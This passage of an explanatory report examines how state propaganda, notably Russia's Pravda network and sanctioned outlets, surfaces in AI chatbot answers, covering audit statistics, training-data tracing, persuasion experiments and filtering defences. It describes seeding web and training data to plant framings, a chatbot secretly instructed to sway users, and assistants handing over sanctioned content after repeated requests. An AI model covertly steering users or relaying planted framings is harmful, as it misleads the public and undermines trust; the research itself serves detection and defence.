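The chatbots behave identically in every row, yet the headline figure more than doubles from top to bottom. For the election audit, ISD asked 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones per state. The third row is an approximation because adversarial questions about disputed claims do not quite match either kind of loaded question ISD used earlier.

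The three rates are also uncertain, because each rests on about 100 answers. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 6–19% for neutral questions and 17–33% for malicious ones. These intervals understate the uncertainty, because the 100 answers come from five questions in five languages and so are not independent. Unlike the neutral questions, several of the malicious ones also explicitly ask for sources or a list of examples, and a request for evidence of Ukrainian war crimes will lead to the outlets that publish the most about them.

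The subject of a prompt matters as well as its tone. Alyukov and colleagues recorded 34 Pravda references, all in response to ten narrow prompts, five from NewsGuard and five that the researchers wrote to match particular Pravda stories. These prompts produced 320 answers, a rate of about 11%. Three prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced 96 answers and no Pravda references. The researchers take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming. It is good evidence that Pravda does not crowd out other sources on well-covered subjects. But someone who floods the web might be targeting the questions that nobody else has answered, so filling a void can itself be a form of grooming. The researchers concede that a campaign could do this, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject.

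Google complained to NPR that its questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. Greene and Shapiro's results support the complaint, since the already low rate of aligned answers fell further for ordinary questions about Ukraine. How far an assistant misleads the public depends on how often people ask each kind of question, and only the companies have those records. A low average also hides who is affected. Someone who has just watched a false video about the monastery that Russia shelled in June 2026 is more likely than most to ask why Ukraine bombed it. (All six chatbots passed that one.)

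An audit that asks few questions gives an uncertain rate even if it collects many answers. If NewsGuard's 450 answers were independent, the 95% interval around its 33.6% rate would be about 29% to 38%. But the answers cover only 15 claims, and if all 30 answers about each claim were the same, the interval would be about 15% to 58%. The correct width is between these two, because chatbots often disagreed about the same claim. Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt, and 21 answers across all prompts supported a false claim. One more prompt for which all 32 answers did so would have raised their rate from 5% to 12%.

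In their 2026 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for this and for not explaining how they chose their questions. Their own audit collected about three answers from each model to each of 6,000 questions. Even if a model's answers to the same question always agreed, the margin of error on a rate of 10% would be less than one percentage point. But a large sample does not settle what counts as an ordinary question, and someone still had to decide which documented narratives and news reports the software would draw on.

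Differences in the questions and small samples can't fully explain the gap between NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues, who used some of the same prompts. Different scoring probably accounts for part of it. The companies may also have corrected some answers. Google told NPR that it had already updated some responses, and the failed searches that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. An audit that reuses published questions can therefore measure the effect of these corrections.

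NPR, unusually, also checked what people would have found without an AI assistant. It ran the same 30 questions through four search engines and counted a failure when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots completely failed less often than the search engines did, even though a search engine needed only one sound link on the page to pass, whether or not anyone would click on it. AI summaries failed more often. Google's debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

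### Russian-language answers in Latvia

The StratCom study found that the language of a question had a much larger effect than ISD had found. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews on questions about the 2026 election. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

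ISD found hardly any difference between the languages it tested, with Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 answers for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for French and German. But it did not test Russian. Russian outlets make up a large part of what a search can find in Russian, while in Western European languages they compete with a large independent press. FDD points out that Russian outlets are also free to read, while many leading newspapers are not.

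Asking in a local language doesn't always lead assistants to local state media. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet and were 79% accurate, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. In both cases, the language of the question changes which pages the assistant reads, and the user can't see what the same question in another language would have turned up.

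The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, while most went to overt Russian state media and institutions. ISD's results were similar, with two Pravda links in the whole set. Pravda features much more in NewsGuard's audit because NewsGuard started from Pravda's stories. Blocking Pravda would therefore leave nearly all of Latvian voters' exposure to these hostile sources in place.

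These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which seems to contradict the data-void account. Both findings could hold if they concern different publishers. Pravda is an obscure network that surfaces when almost nothing else matches the question, while a state news agency with a large archive and a familiar name can rank well on widely covered subjects. Data voids would then explain many of the Pravda citations, and ordinary search ranking would explain most of the rest.

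Exposure did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the assistants' retrieval practices, rather than coordinated interference, caused most of the difference between languages. A campaign aimed at this election should have produced a rise, but the flat trend is little evidence against a campaign that has run at a constant rate for years. For comparison, the researchers asked about Sweden's 2026 election in Russian and found hostile-state sources in 20.9% of answers. They attribute the higher Latvian figure to the country's Russian-language media, which Moscow has long tried to influence, although the two sets of election questions may also have differed in other ways.

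The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. The citation count does not measure how often the answers adopted those sources' framing.

### Training or search

The chatbots NPR tested all had internet access, so its results combine what the models learned in training with what they retrieved online. Investigators can separate the two in several ways, each of which shows something different.

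The simplest method is to turn search off. Suzgun and colleagues did this with news questions about events more recent than the models' training data, and accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. When search was on, they traced more than 70% of the errors to retrieval, where the chatbot had found the wrong source or missed the relevant content. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always got the answer right.

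The test shows whether training data or search is enough to produce a planted framing. If the framing is just as common with search off, removing the planted pages from search results would not eliminate it. The test can't identify which publisher the framing came from, because many outlets carry the same stories. With search off, an assistant may also hedge or decline when asked about recent events, which leaves the auditor fewer explanations to compare.

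A second approach uses events from after training ended. The model can't have seen articles about them in training, so any specific detail in its answer must come from retrieval or guesswork. The claims in NPR's mid-July test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so at least the latest were probably too recent for the models to have learned. Invented claims provide an even cleaner test. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), researchers made up claims and checked ChatGPT's answers about them before putting any supporting pages online. If the answers change once the pages are up, the pages are the most likely cause, unless the company updated the model in the meantime.

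This works better for facts than for framings. Suzgun and colleagues' questions had five options, so random guessing would score 20%, but models without search got more than half right on news that wasn't in their training data, because they could infer a good deal from earlier information. A framing can carry over in the same way. Suppose a second bridge falls near Aldmoor after training ends, and the model was trained on hundreds of articles that blame the first collapse on the weather. It may search for "bridge collapse flood" and present the second collapse as another natural disaster. The explanation would then come from the model's weights, even if all its facts came from retrieved pages.

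Investigators who have access to the training data can also search it directly. Those who don't can use indirect tests, such as the text completions that DFRLab ran and the slogans that Waight and colleagues had commercial models finish. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) could search the data directly in *OLMoTrace* because they studied the OLMo models, whose developer publishes all the training data. The largest model's data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

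The OLMoTrace tool finds every stretch of an answer that also occurs word for word in the training data. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found web pages with those exact words. It can search so much text because it has an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows, and can look up a phrase roughly as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the stretches with the least common words, about 23 in an average answer of 458 tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

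A match proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model got it from the matched page, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the results as causes. If an answer about Aldmoor contains "record floodwater washed the gravel from under a pier", OLMoTrace might return the press office's statement, several of its forty reprints and a hostile editorial that quotes it. The match doesn't show which of these influenced the answer, or whether the model would have written much the same sentence without any of them.

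The absence of a match proves even less about a framing, because a model can repeat an explanation in its own words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how small changes weaken this kind of search. In its tests, variables in code snippets were renamed before the search for the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token fragments but scored 30 to 45 points lower on passages longer than 15 tokens. The score measures how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, and synonyms would have the same effect on text taken from a press release.

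If an assistant uses a distinctive phrase from a planted report and an exact search finds the phrase nowhere in the model's training data, the model either retrieved the phrase or produced it by chance. Outsiders can run this search only on models whose training data is public, though OpenAI or Google could run it on their own models.

Influence estimates come closest to measuring whether a training document caused an answer. They compare the direction in which the document moves the model's weights with the direction that would make a given answer more likely. If the two directions are similar, training on the document made the answer more likely.

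The toy model of Aldmoor from earlier is small enough to do this by hand. It gave the flood a probability of 20%, budget cuts 50% and bad design 30%. An article blaming the flood pushes the three scores in the proportions +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, which is also the direction that makes the flood answer more likely. An article blaming budget cuts pushes them by −0.2, +0.5 and −0.3. Multiplying each article's numbers by those for the flood answer, and adding up, gives its influence on that answer:

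- flood article: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.98
- budget-cuts article: −0.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.32

With the same learning rate of 0.5, the estimate predicts that one flood article multiplies the flood's probability by e^0.49, raising it from 20% to about 33%. The actual training step raised it to 32%. A budget-cuts article has the opposite effect and is about a third as strong.

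Unlike a text search, this method could identify a document that shares no wording with the answer. The full version, known as influence functions, also accounts for how the rest of the training data would counteract the change in the model's weights. This correction takes a lot of computation, and Liu and colleagues describe influence functions as effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens. The method also predicts the result of a training run that nobody has carried out. The prediction is most reliable for small changes, such as removing one article, but a seeding campaign may involve thousands. The estimates could still help narrow down which documents to leave out when training a second model for comparison.

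### Scoring a framing

Every audit in the table would pass the weather account of Aldmoor, so an audit of framing has to score the explanation itself.

Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark from the government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute that ranks dozens of models by whether they take positions on subjects Russia uses in its "strategic narratives". The benchmark covers more than single falsehoods, but it scores a model higher for avoiding a position and does not record which explanation the model gave.

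Euronews (2026) reports on a study that scored four versions of the French company Mistral's models from 1 to 5 on each of 14 themes, where 1 meant amplifying misleading or false claims and 5 meant a balanced response. All four scored below 40% for detecting Kremlin talking points. This scale gives more detail than a pass or fail, but it combines accuracy and balance in one number. For example, one theme is the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastward, which depends partly on what counts as a promise. A low score on that theme could mean that the model either made a false statement or gave a one-sided reading of a real dispute.

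*Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often assistants repeat planted framings. It measured which side's account of the war in Ukraine each model's answers were closer to, and scored the answers in five categories, including narrative framing, emotional manipulation, the credibility of sources and the choice of place names. Each model's leaning was stable across prompts, but the usual tests of factual accuracy did not detect it.

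For Aldmoor, before collecting any answers, investigators would write down how the press office's account fills each of Entman's four functions and note that it omits the cracked pin and the postponed inspections. They would then code every answer to the neutral question for each of these elements separately, instead of giving it a single label. The invented figures below show how the results might look for 200 answers with search off and 200 with it on.

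| What the coders record | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| The flood is the main cause | 22% | 48% |
| The flood is the main cause, with no attribution | 15% | 40% |
| Praise for the road crews is the only judgment offered | 4% | 9% |
| The cracked pin is missing | 10% | 35% |
| At least one statement is false | 2% | 2% |

All rows but the last show that, with search, the answers moved towards the press office's account, mostly by changing the cause they gave and leaving out the crack. The answers usually stated the cause as the assistant's own finding. Someone auditing only for false claims would report just the last row and conclude that search had made no difference.

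This kind of coding takes judgment, so two people should label the same answers without seeing each other's work. Raw agreement overstates their reliability because some of it happens by chance. If each coder marks 30% of answers as blaming the flood, they would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. For a pair who agree on 88% of answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.71, which most researchers would consider good but not excellent.

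With thousands of answers, a language model would have to do the coding, and its mistakes matter most when a framing is rare. Suppose the model labels 8% of answers as blaming the flood. On a sample that people have also coded, it catches 90% of the answers that blame the flood and wrongly flags 3% of those that don't. The true share is then (8 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or about 5.7%, which is more than a quarter below the model's figure. Any audit that uses automatic scoring to report rates of a few percent needs a correction like this.

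FDD's objection that nobody has a universal standard for bias has less force here, because investigators can measure how closely the answers resemble one account of Aldmoor, and whether the resemblance changes when the assistant can read that account, without deciding which account is fair. They do need a control, because assistants may blame floods for bridge collapses anyway. Asking the same questions about a similar collapse that no press office had written about would show how much of the 48% this tendency accounts for.

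## Effects on people who read the answers

An audit could find that half of an assistant's answers blame the Aldmoor collapse on the flood, but the people who read them might still blame the council. Whether a slanted explanation changes readers' minds is also a separate question from whether AI can persuade people when instructed to, which it clearly can. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But in such experiments, researchers instruct the model to persuade and pay people to take part, and neither is usually true when an assistant gives a default explanation.

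### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

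The chatbot used by 1,422 people had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone). It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, each of the 632 people in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

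The covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average.

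One reason for the gap is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added suggested topics and an economics story to the platform to create more openings.

The rarity of the argument explains only part of why the covert conversations had less effect than the open one. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who met the argument, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert conversations made a weaker argument because they mentioned basic income only in passing, in about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

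A planted framing would reach people differently, because an assistant's explanation of Aldmoor takes up the whole answer whenever someone asks about Aldmoor, while the chatbot had to bring up basic income when the user was discussing something else. It would also be harder to notice, because someone who asks why a bridge fell and gets an answer about the weather sees no change of subject. The covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was far more conspicuous in May 2025, when it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

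The 1-point result therefore probably understates the effect on a person who asks about the subject. But few people ask about any given subject. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the researchers' platform and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Velez and colleagues did not test a chatbot that draws on slanted sources, but they think one could have a larger effect.

An earlier experiment on the same platform is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. The researchers paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to one group that social media benefits mental health and did not bring up any harms unprompted, while it gave the other group a balanced account. The groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations that week, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

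### Accurate accounts with a slant

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of how a framing that nobody requested affects readers. They had 1,912 people read short, factually accurate accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

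Compared with Wikipedia, the default version made opinions more liberal by 0.10 points on a five-point scale (0.14 standard deviations), and the deliberately liberal version did so by 0.21 points. The default result is fragile because it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia has framings of its own, so the experiment measured the difference between two accounts, not how far either was from a neutral one.

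Summaries at the top of search results can have a somewhat larger effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations in the matching direction, compared with pages without a summary. Support for related policies moved by 0.23 after a summary about harms, but not detectably after one about benefits. Summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, which suggests that a planted framing would influence readers most on obscure subjects.

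### Writing and deciding with a slanted model

Larger effects have appeared when people worked with the model's text. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant built on GPT-3 whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey moved towards it by about 0.2 standard deviations.

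The suggestions also affected participants who spent four to six minutes on their posts, which suggests that people weren't accepting them just to finish sooner. Only 10% of the people whose opinion the suggestions supported, and 30% of those whose opinion they contradicted, said that the suggestions were unbalanced.

Some of the same researchers repeated the test with 2,582 people and newer models. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found that suggestions shown while people typed changed their attitudes more than the same arguments shown in a list. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first of the two experiments, which was on standardized testing. They moved even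 among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city's spare funds among four services after consulting a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or no partisan instructions. Democrats who consulted the conservative model took 5.7% of the money away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model gave education 5.0% more and public safety 6.6% less.

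The partisan models differed from the neutral one in framing, but not significantly in persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. The conservative model's answers referred to the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal model's to a more equitable society. Because the models were instructed to take a side, the experiment shows that framing can accompany changed decisions, but not how much a milder, unplanned framing would change them.

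In a second task, people learned about little-known policies from the same models. On policies that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved people from both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. The neutral model evidently had its own default. Any experiment that uses an ordinary model as its baseline doesn't measure the effect of such a default.

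### When warnings work

A warning reduced AI's influence in two experiments, one reported by Orchinik and Rand (2026) in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* and the other by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no benefit, and "AI-generated" labels also had none in an experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*.

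| Study | People | Source of influence | Warning | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | Chatbot instructed to change their view | Models may have motives and select information | 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | Chatbot correcting an economic misconception | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 28% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second experiment | 1,097 | Slanted writing suggestions | The suggestions are biased | None |
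| Experiment described by Hedrih | Over 1,500 | Messages about public policies | AI wrote this | None |

The warnings that worked came before conversations in which a chatbot argued for a position and participants could argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants who got the strongest warning wrote more and disputed more. A suggestion that appears in the middle of a user's own sentence gives them less to dispute, and readers may not recognize an explanation of why a bridge fell as an argument. If so, planted framings would be among the cases where warnings help least, although participants in these four experiments did not read ordinary explanations.

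*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning containing no argument made people less likely to adopt the bias of an AI aid that helped them classify tissue samples. But those people could check the aid's advice against the sample in front of them, whereas the weather account of Aldmoor contains no error for readers to find.

Noticing a slant may not protect people from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiments, the 54% of people who recognised a partisan model's bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. The groups were small, and the people who noticed may have differed from the others in other ways.

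### Small effects on many people

People who worry about small effects usually point to the number of users. Röttger and colleagues suggest that if a popular model tended to write negatively about AI regulation, it could plausibly turn its users, and eventually society, against regulation. Karell makes a related point about repetition in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, where he says the effects his team found are modest "but could compound" for someone who often asks chatbots for facts.

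The effect on a population is the share of people who read the answers multiplied by the average change among those readers. Suppose 5% of the 200,000 voters around Aldmoor ask an assistant about the collapse, and its answers lower the share of those readers who blame the council by 4 percentage points. Then 400 fewer people, or 0.2% of voters, would blame the council. Effects this small could decide a very close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, but most surveys would not detect them.

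A default also pushes all its readers the same way, while the slants of competing newspapers partly cancel out. This is the best reason to take the argument seriously. But the effect depends on what users would have read instead. If they would have read a newspaper that also blamed the flood, the assistant has changed little.

The weekly surveys in the basic-income experiment showed no sign that the effect grew with repetition. The third of participants with the most predicted openings encountered 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any more. However, they averaged fewer than two conversations containing these arguments in eight weeks, far fewer than someone who asks an assistant about the same war every day would have.

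Velez and colleagues also expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. Obscure subjects have fewer readers, but those readers have weaker opinions, so a planted framing may affect each of them the most.

### Opinions and causes

Most of these experiments asked people whether they supported something. A framing mainly changes what people see as the problem and what they think caused it, and those beliefs can change while opinions on policy stay the same. Someone who reads the weather account of Aldmoor may stop blaming the council but still favour yearly bridge inspections, and a survey about inspections would not detect that change.

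The social-media experiment provides some evidence for this. The table shows how far the one-sided account moved agreement with each statement compared with the balanced account, in standard deviations.

| Statement | That week | About nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | −0.19 | −0.07 |
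| Social media does more good than harm for mental health | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Social media helps people stay connected | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Children under 16 should be banned from social media | −0.05 | 0.00 |

People became less likely to see social media as a cause of harm, or to think that scientists do, but the change in support for a ban was too small to distinguish from zero. A survey asking only about the ban would have missed the effect. The drop in the belief about scientists lasted longest and was still about 0.1 eight weeks after the first survey. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

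A direct test would give people different answers about a bridge collapse and ask them a week later to explain in their own words why the bridge fell. If 20% named the flood after one version and 30% after another, about 290 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the experiments above recruited far more people than that.

### From answers back to sources

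People who read an assistant's explanation may repeat it in a blog post or a local news story, sometimes in the assistant's own words. That text can then reach other assistants through training or search and look like an independent source.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop in experiments. The first part is the best documented, because Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges confirm that the model's opinion had entered the posts, which were written for other people. Hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), and AI-assisted text favours particular words and rhetorical patterns. The retracted paper that cited bixonimania, an invented disease, gave it a more respectable source. At the other end of the loop, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that models trained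 on other models' answers took on those models' leanings, but the answers had not passed through human writers or the web.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a laboratory experiment with pictures of faces. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgments more biased. None of these studies followed a framing from an assistant's answer to a published page and then to a later model's answer.

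Such a loop strengthens a framing only if the assistant uses it more often than its sources do. Suppose 60 of 300 articles about Aldmoor, or 20%, blame the flood. People then publish another 100, of which 40 take their explanation from the assistant. Of the other 60, 20% blame the flood, as before. If the assistant blames the flood in 20% of its answers, the share of all articles that blame it stays at 20%. The share rises to 23% if the assistant blames the flood in half of its answers, and to 28% if it does so in all of them.

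By the same arithmetic, an assistant that always blamed budget cuts, the leading explanation in the older articles, would raise that explanation's share from 50% to 55%. The loop would therefore often reinforce what most sources already say, and would increase a planted framing's share only once the assistant had begun to overuse it. The loop would work faster on obscure subjects. With ten older articles and ten new ones in the same proportions, an assistant that always blamed the flood would raise the flood's share from 20% to 36%.

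## Defences and their costs

A developer can deal with planted text before training, when the assistant searches, or when it writes its answer. Filtering before training keeps a framing out of the weights, but the developer has to judge billions of pages without knowing what users will ask. Filtering search results requires judging only a few pages per question, but it can't change what the model has already learned.

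### Filtering the corpus

A blocklist is the easiest filter to apply. A list of the Pravda network's domains removes every page on them, but it misses the same stories on other sites, and someone has to know which domains to list.

Audits can supply the names. DFRLab recommends auditing public archives such as Common Crawl, because small developers and makers of open models depend on them most and are the least likely to filter them carefully. Many developers could share the results of one audit. But DFRLab's own audit looked for operations that investigators had already exposed, so it could not have found an unknown one. An auditor could instead collect every page about a subject, such as Aldmoor, and group those that share long passages. This would find the press office's forty reprints even if nobody had suspected the press office, but it would take much more computation and would miss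 rewrites.

The instruction tuning in Graf and colleagues' experiment showed that DFRLab is too pessimistic about removing harmful text from a model's weights. DFRLab believes that only a full retrain can remove it, and therefore considers filtering vital.

Blocklists are little use against planted comments, which sit on other people's respectable pages. Graf and colleagues suggest three filters for them, but did not test any:

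- **Separate treatment of comments.** Software would either drop comments when it extracts a page's text or hold them to stricter standards. Dropping them would stop most of this planting. But readers often dispute an article's framing in the comments, and on a forum the comments are the whole page.
- **Filtering by provenance.** Pages where strangers can post without an account would count for less. The owner's own text would then lose weight because of what a visitor might have added.
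- **Comparing snapshots.** A page would count as riskier if new comments had appeared on it between one crawl and the next. Genuine comments also arrive after an article goes up, so this would flag ordinary discussion too.

All three defences are designed to detect text that outsiders have added to other people's pages. They would miss Pravda, Clock Tower X and government newspapers, which publish on their own sites.

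Website owners could also require commenters to register. WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, accepts comments without an account by default. They estimate that 0.13% of attempts on random pages reach a corpus, so getting 250 documents in would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. If nine-tenths of the open comment forms started requiring registration, it would take 1.9 million. But in either case only about 6,300 attempts would end in a posted comment, and software can easily search for open forms. Registration would mostly slow campaigns down rather than stop them, and the sites would lose readers who don't want to register.

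### Why state media are harder to filter than spam

Quality filters catch much spam because it tends to be repetitive and badly written. They are less likely to catch scripted news, which is competently written. Most copies of scripted news are also on ordinary sites, so even a perfect blocklist of known government and news sites would leave in 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media.

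Matching the text itself would catch more, but the developer would first need a large collection of the originals. It would also remove a lot of other material. Nearly a quarter of the documents that mentioned one political keyword matched. A filter that drops whole documents would remove pages that quote an official slogan to criticise it, as well as pages that have one official passage among unrelated items.

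Filtering does the most damage in languages with little other text. Suppose a government wrote 300 of the 500 articles about its own record in the national language. Filtering them out leaves 200, or 150 if the filter also removes 50 that quote official statements at length. Emigrants and foreign broadcasters may have written most of those 150, and they have framings of their own. The model would also lose much of its material on local place names, laws and vaccination schedules. Graf and colleagues point out that planted text can saturate a smaller language more easily, so these languages often also have the greatest need for a filter.

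A developer could keep the text but mark where it came from, since the results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to discount text with an unreliable marker. It could also add text, for example by paying for translations of independent reporting. Adding text worked better than removing it in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but the developer would then be seeding a framing itself and would have to defend its choice of reporting.

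### A legal ban and a search index

Blocking a site from an assistant's search results takes effect at once and is easy to reverse. Assistants have kept citing sources that governments have banned, even though a ban might seem enough reason to block a site.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked five models questions based on them, in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine used soldiers' corpses in meat products.

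Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the researchers asked leading questions, which raise such figures. OpenAI said the researchers had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said they had tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant. But even one citation would show that a search could still return a sanctioned organisation's pages.

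A sanctions list names organisations, but a search index stores web addresses, so someone has to match each address to a name on the list and repeat the work whenever the material moves. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links across a group of connected sites. Pravda's copies of RT articles create the same problem.

The EU's sanctions on Russian media are quite broad. According to Science Feedback, the European Commission said in May 2024 that they forbid making the sanctioned outlets' content available to EU audiences through platforms or search engines. EU DisinfoLab reports that the EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that the ban on RT covers free websites that run on donations.

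In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested compliance by asking six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets banned in the EU. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised articles, with links and word-for-word excerpts. They sometimes did so after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's Vibe refused at first but supplied the content after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused throughout. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and to begin infringement proceedings against the others.

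Meta AI's refusals show that assistants can comply with a ban, but they also obstruct journalists who have a good reason to ask what RT told its audience. RSF's testers asked for these outlets by name, so the results show whether assistants enforce a ban but offer little evidence of which framing a neutral question would bring up. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025.

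Labelling sources is a milder measure. A search system could attach "Russian state media" to every passage from RT and instruct the assistant to repeat the label. The journalist would still get an answer, and a reader could discount the source. But the label might also make the model give a passage more weight, since Schuster and colleagues found that models favour information from governments over information from individuals. The instruction would therefore also have to explain what the label means.

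### A defence against optimised pages

Blocking and labelling both depend on knowing who runs a site. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect pages rewritten to appeal to AI search, whoever owned them. Such a page keeps its original facts, so fact-checking does not expose it. Its added statistics, references and confident phrasing are also common in good pages, so filtering out pages with those features would also remove good sources.

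Their system, GEO Defender, works in two places. It first adjusts the reranker, a small model that scores the pages a search has found and passes the best five to the assistant. The researchers trained an add-on for the reranker on sets of three pages: an original, a rewritten version of it, and another page relevant to the same question. For each page they calculated how far the add-on changed its ranking:

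r = log(new ranking probability ÷ old ranking probability)

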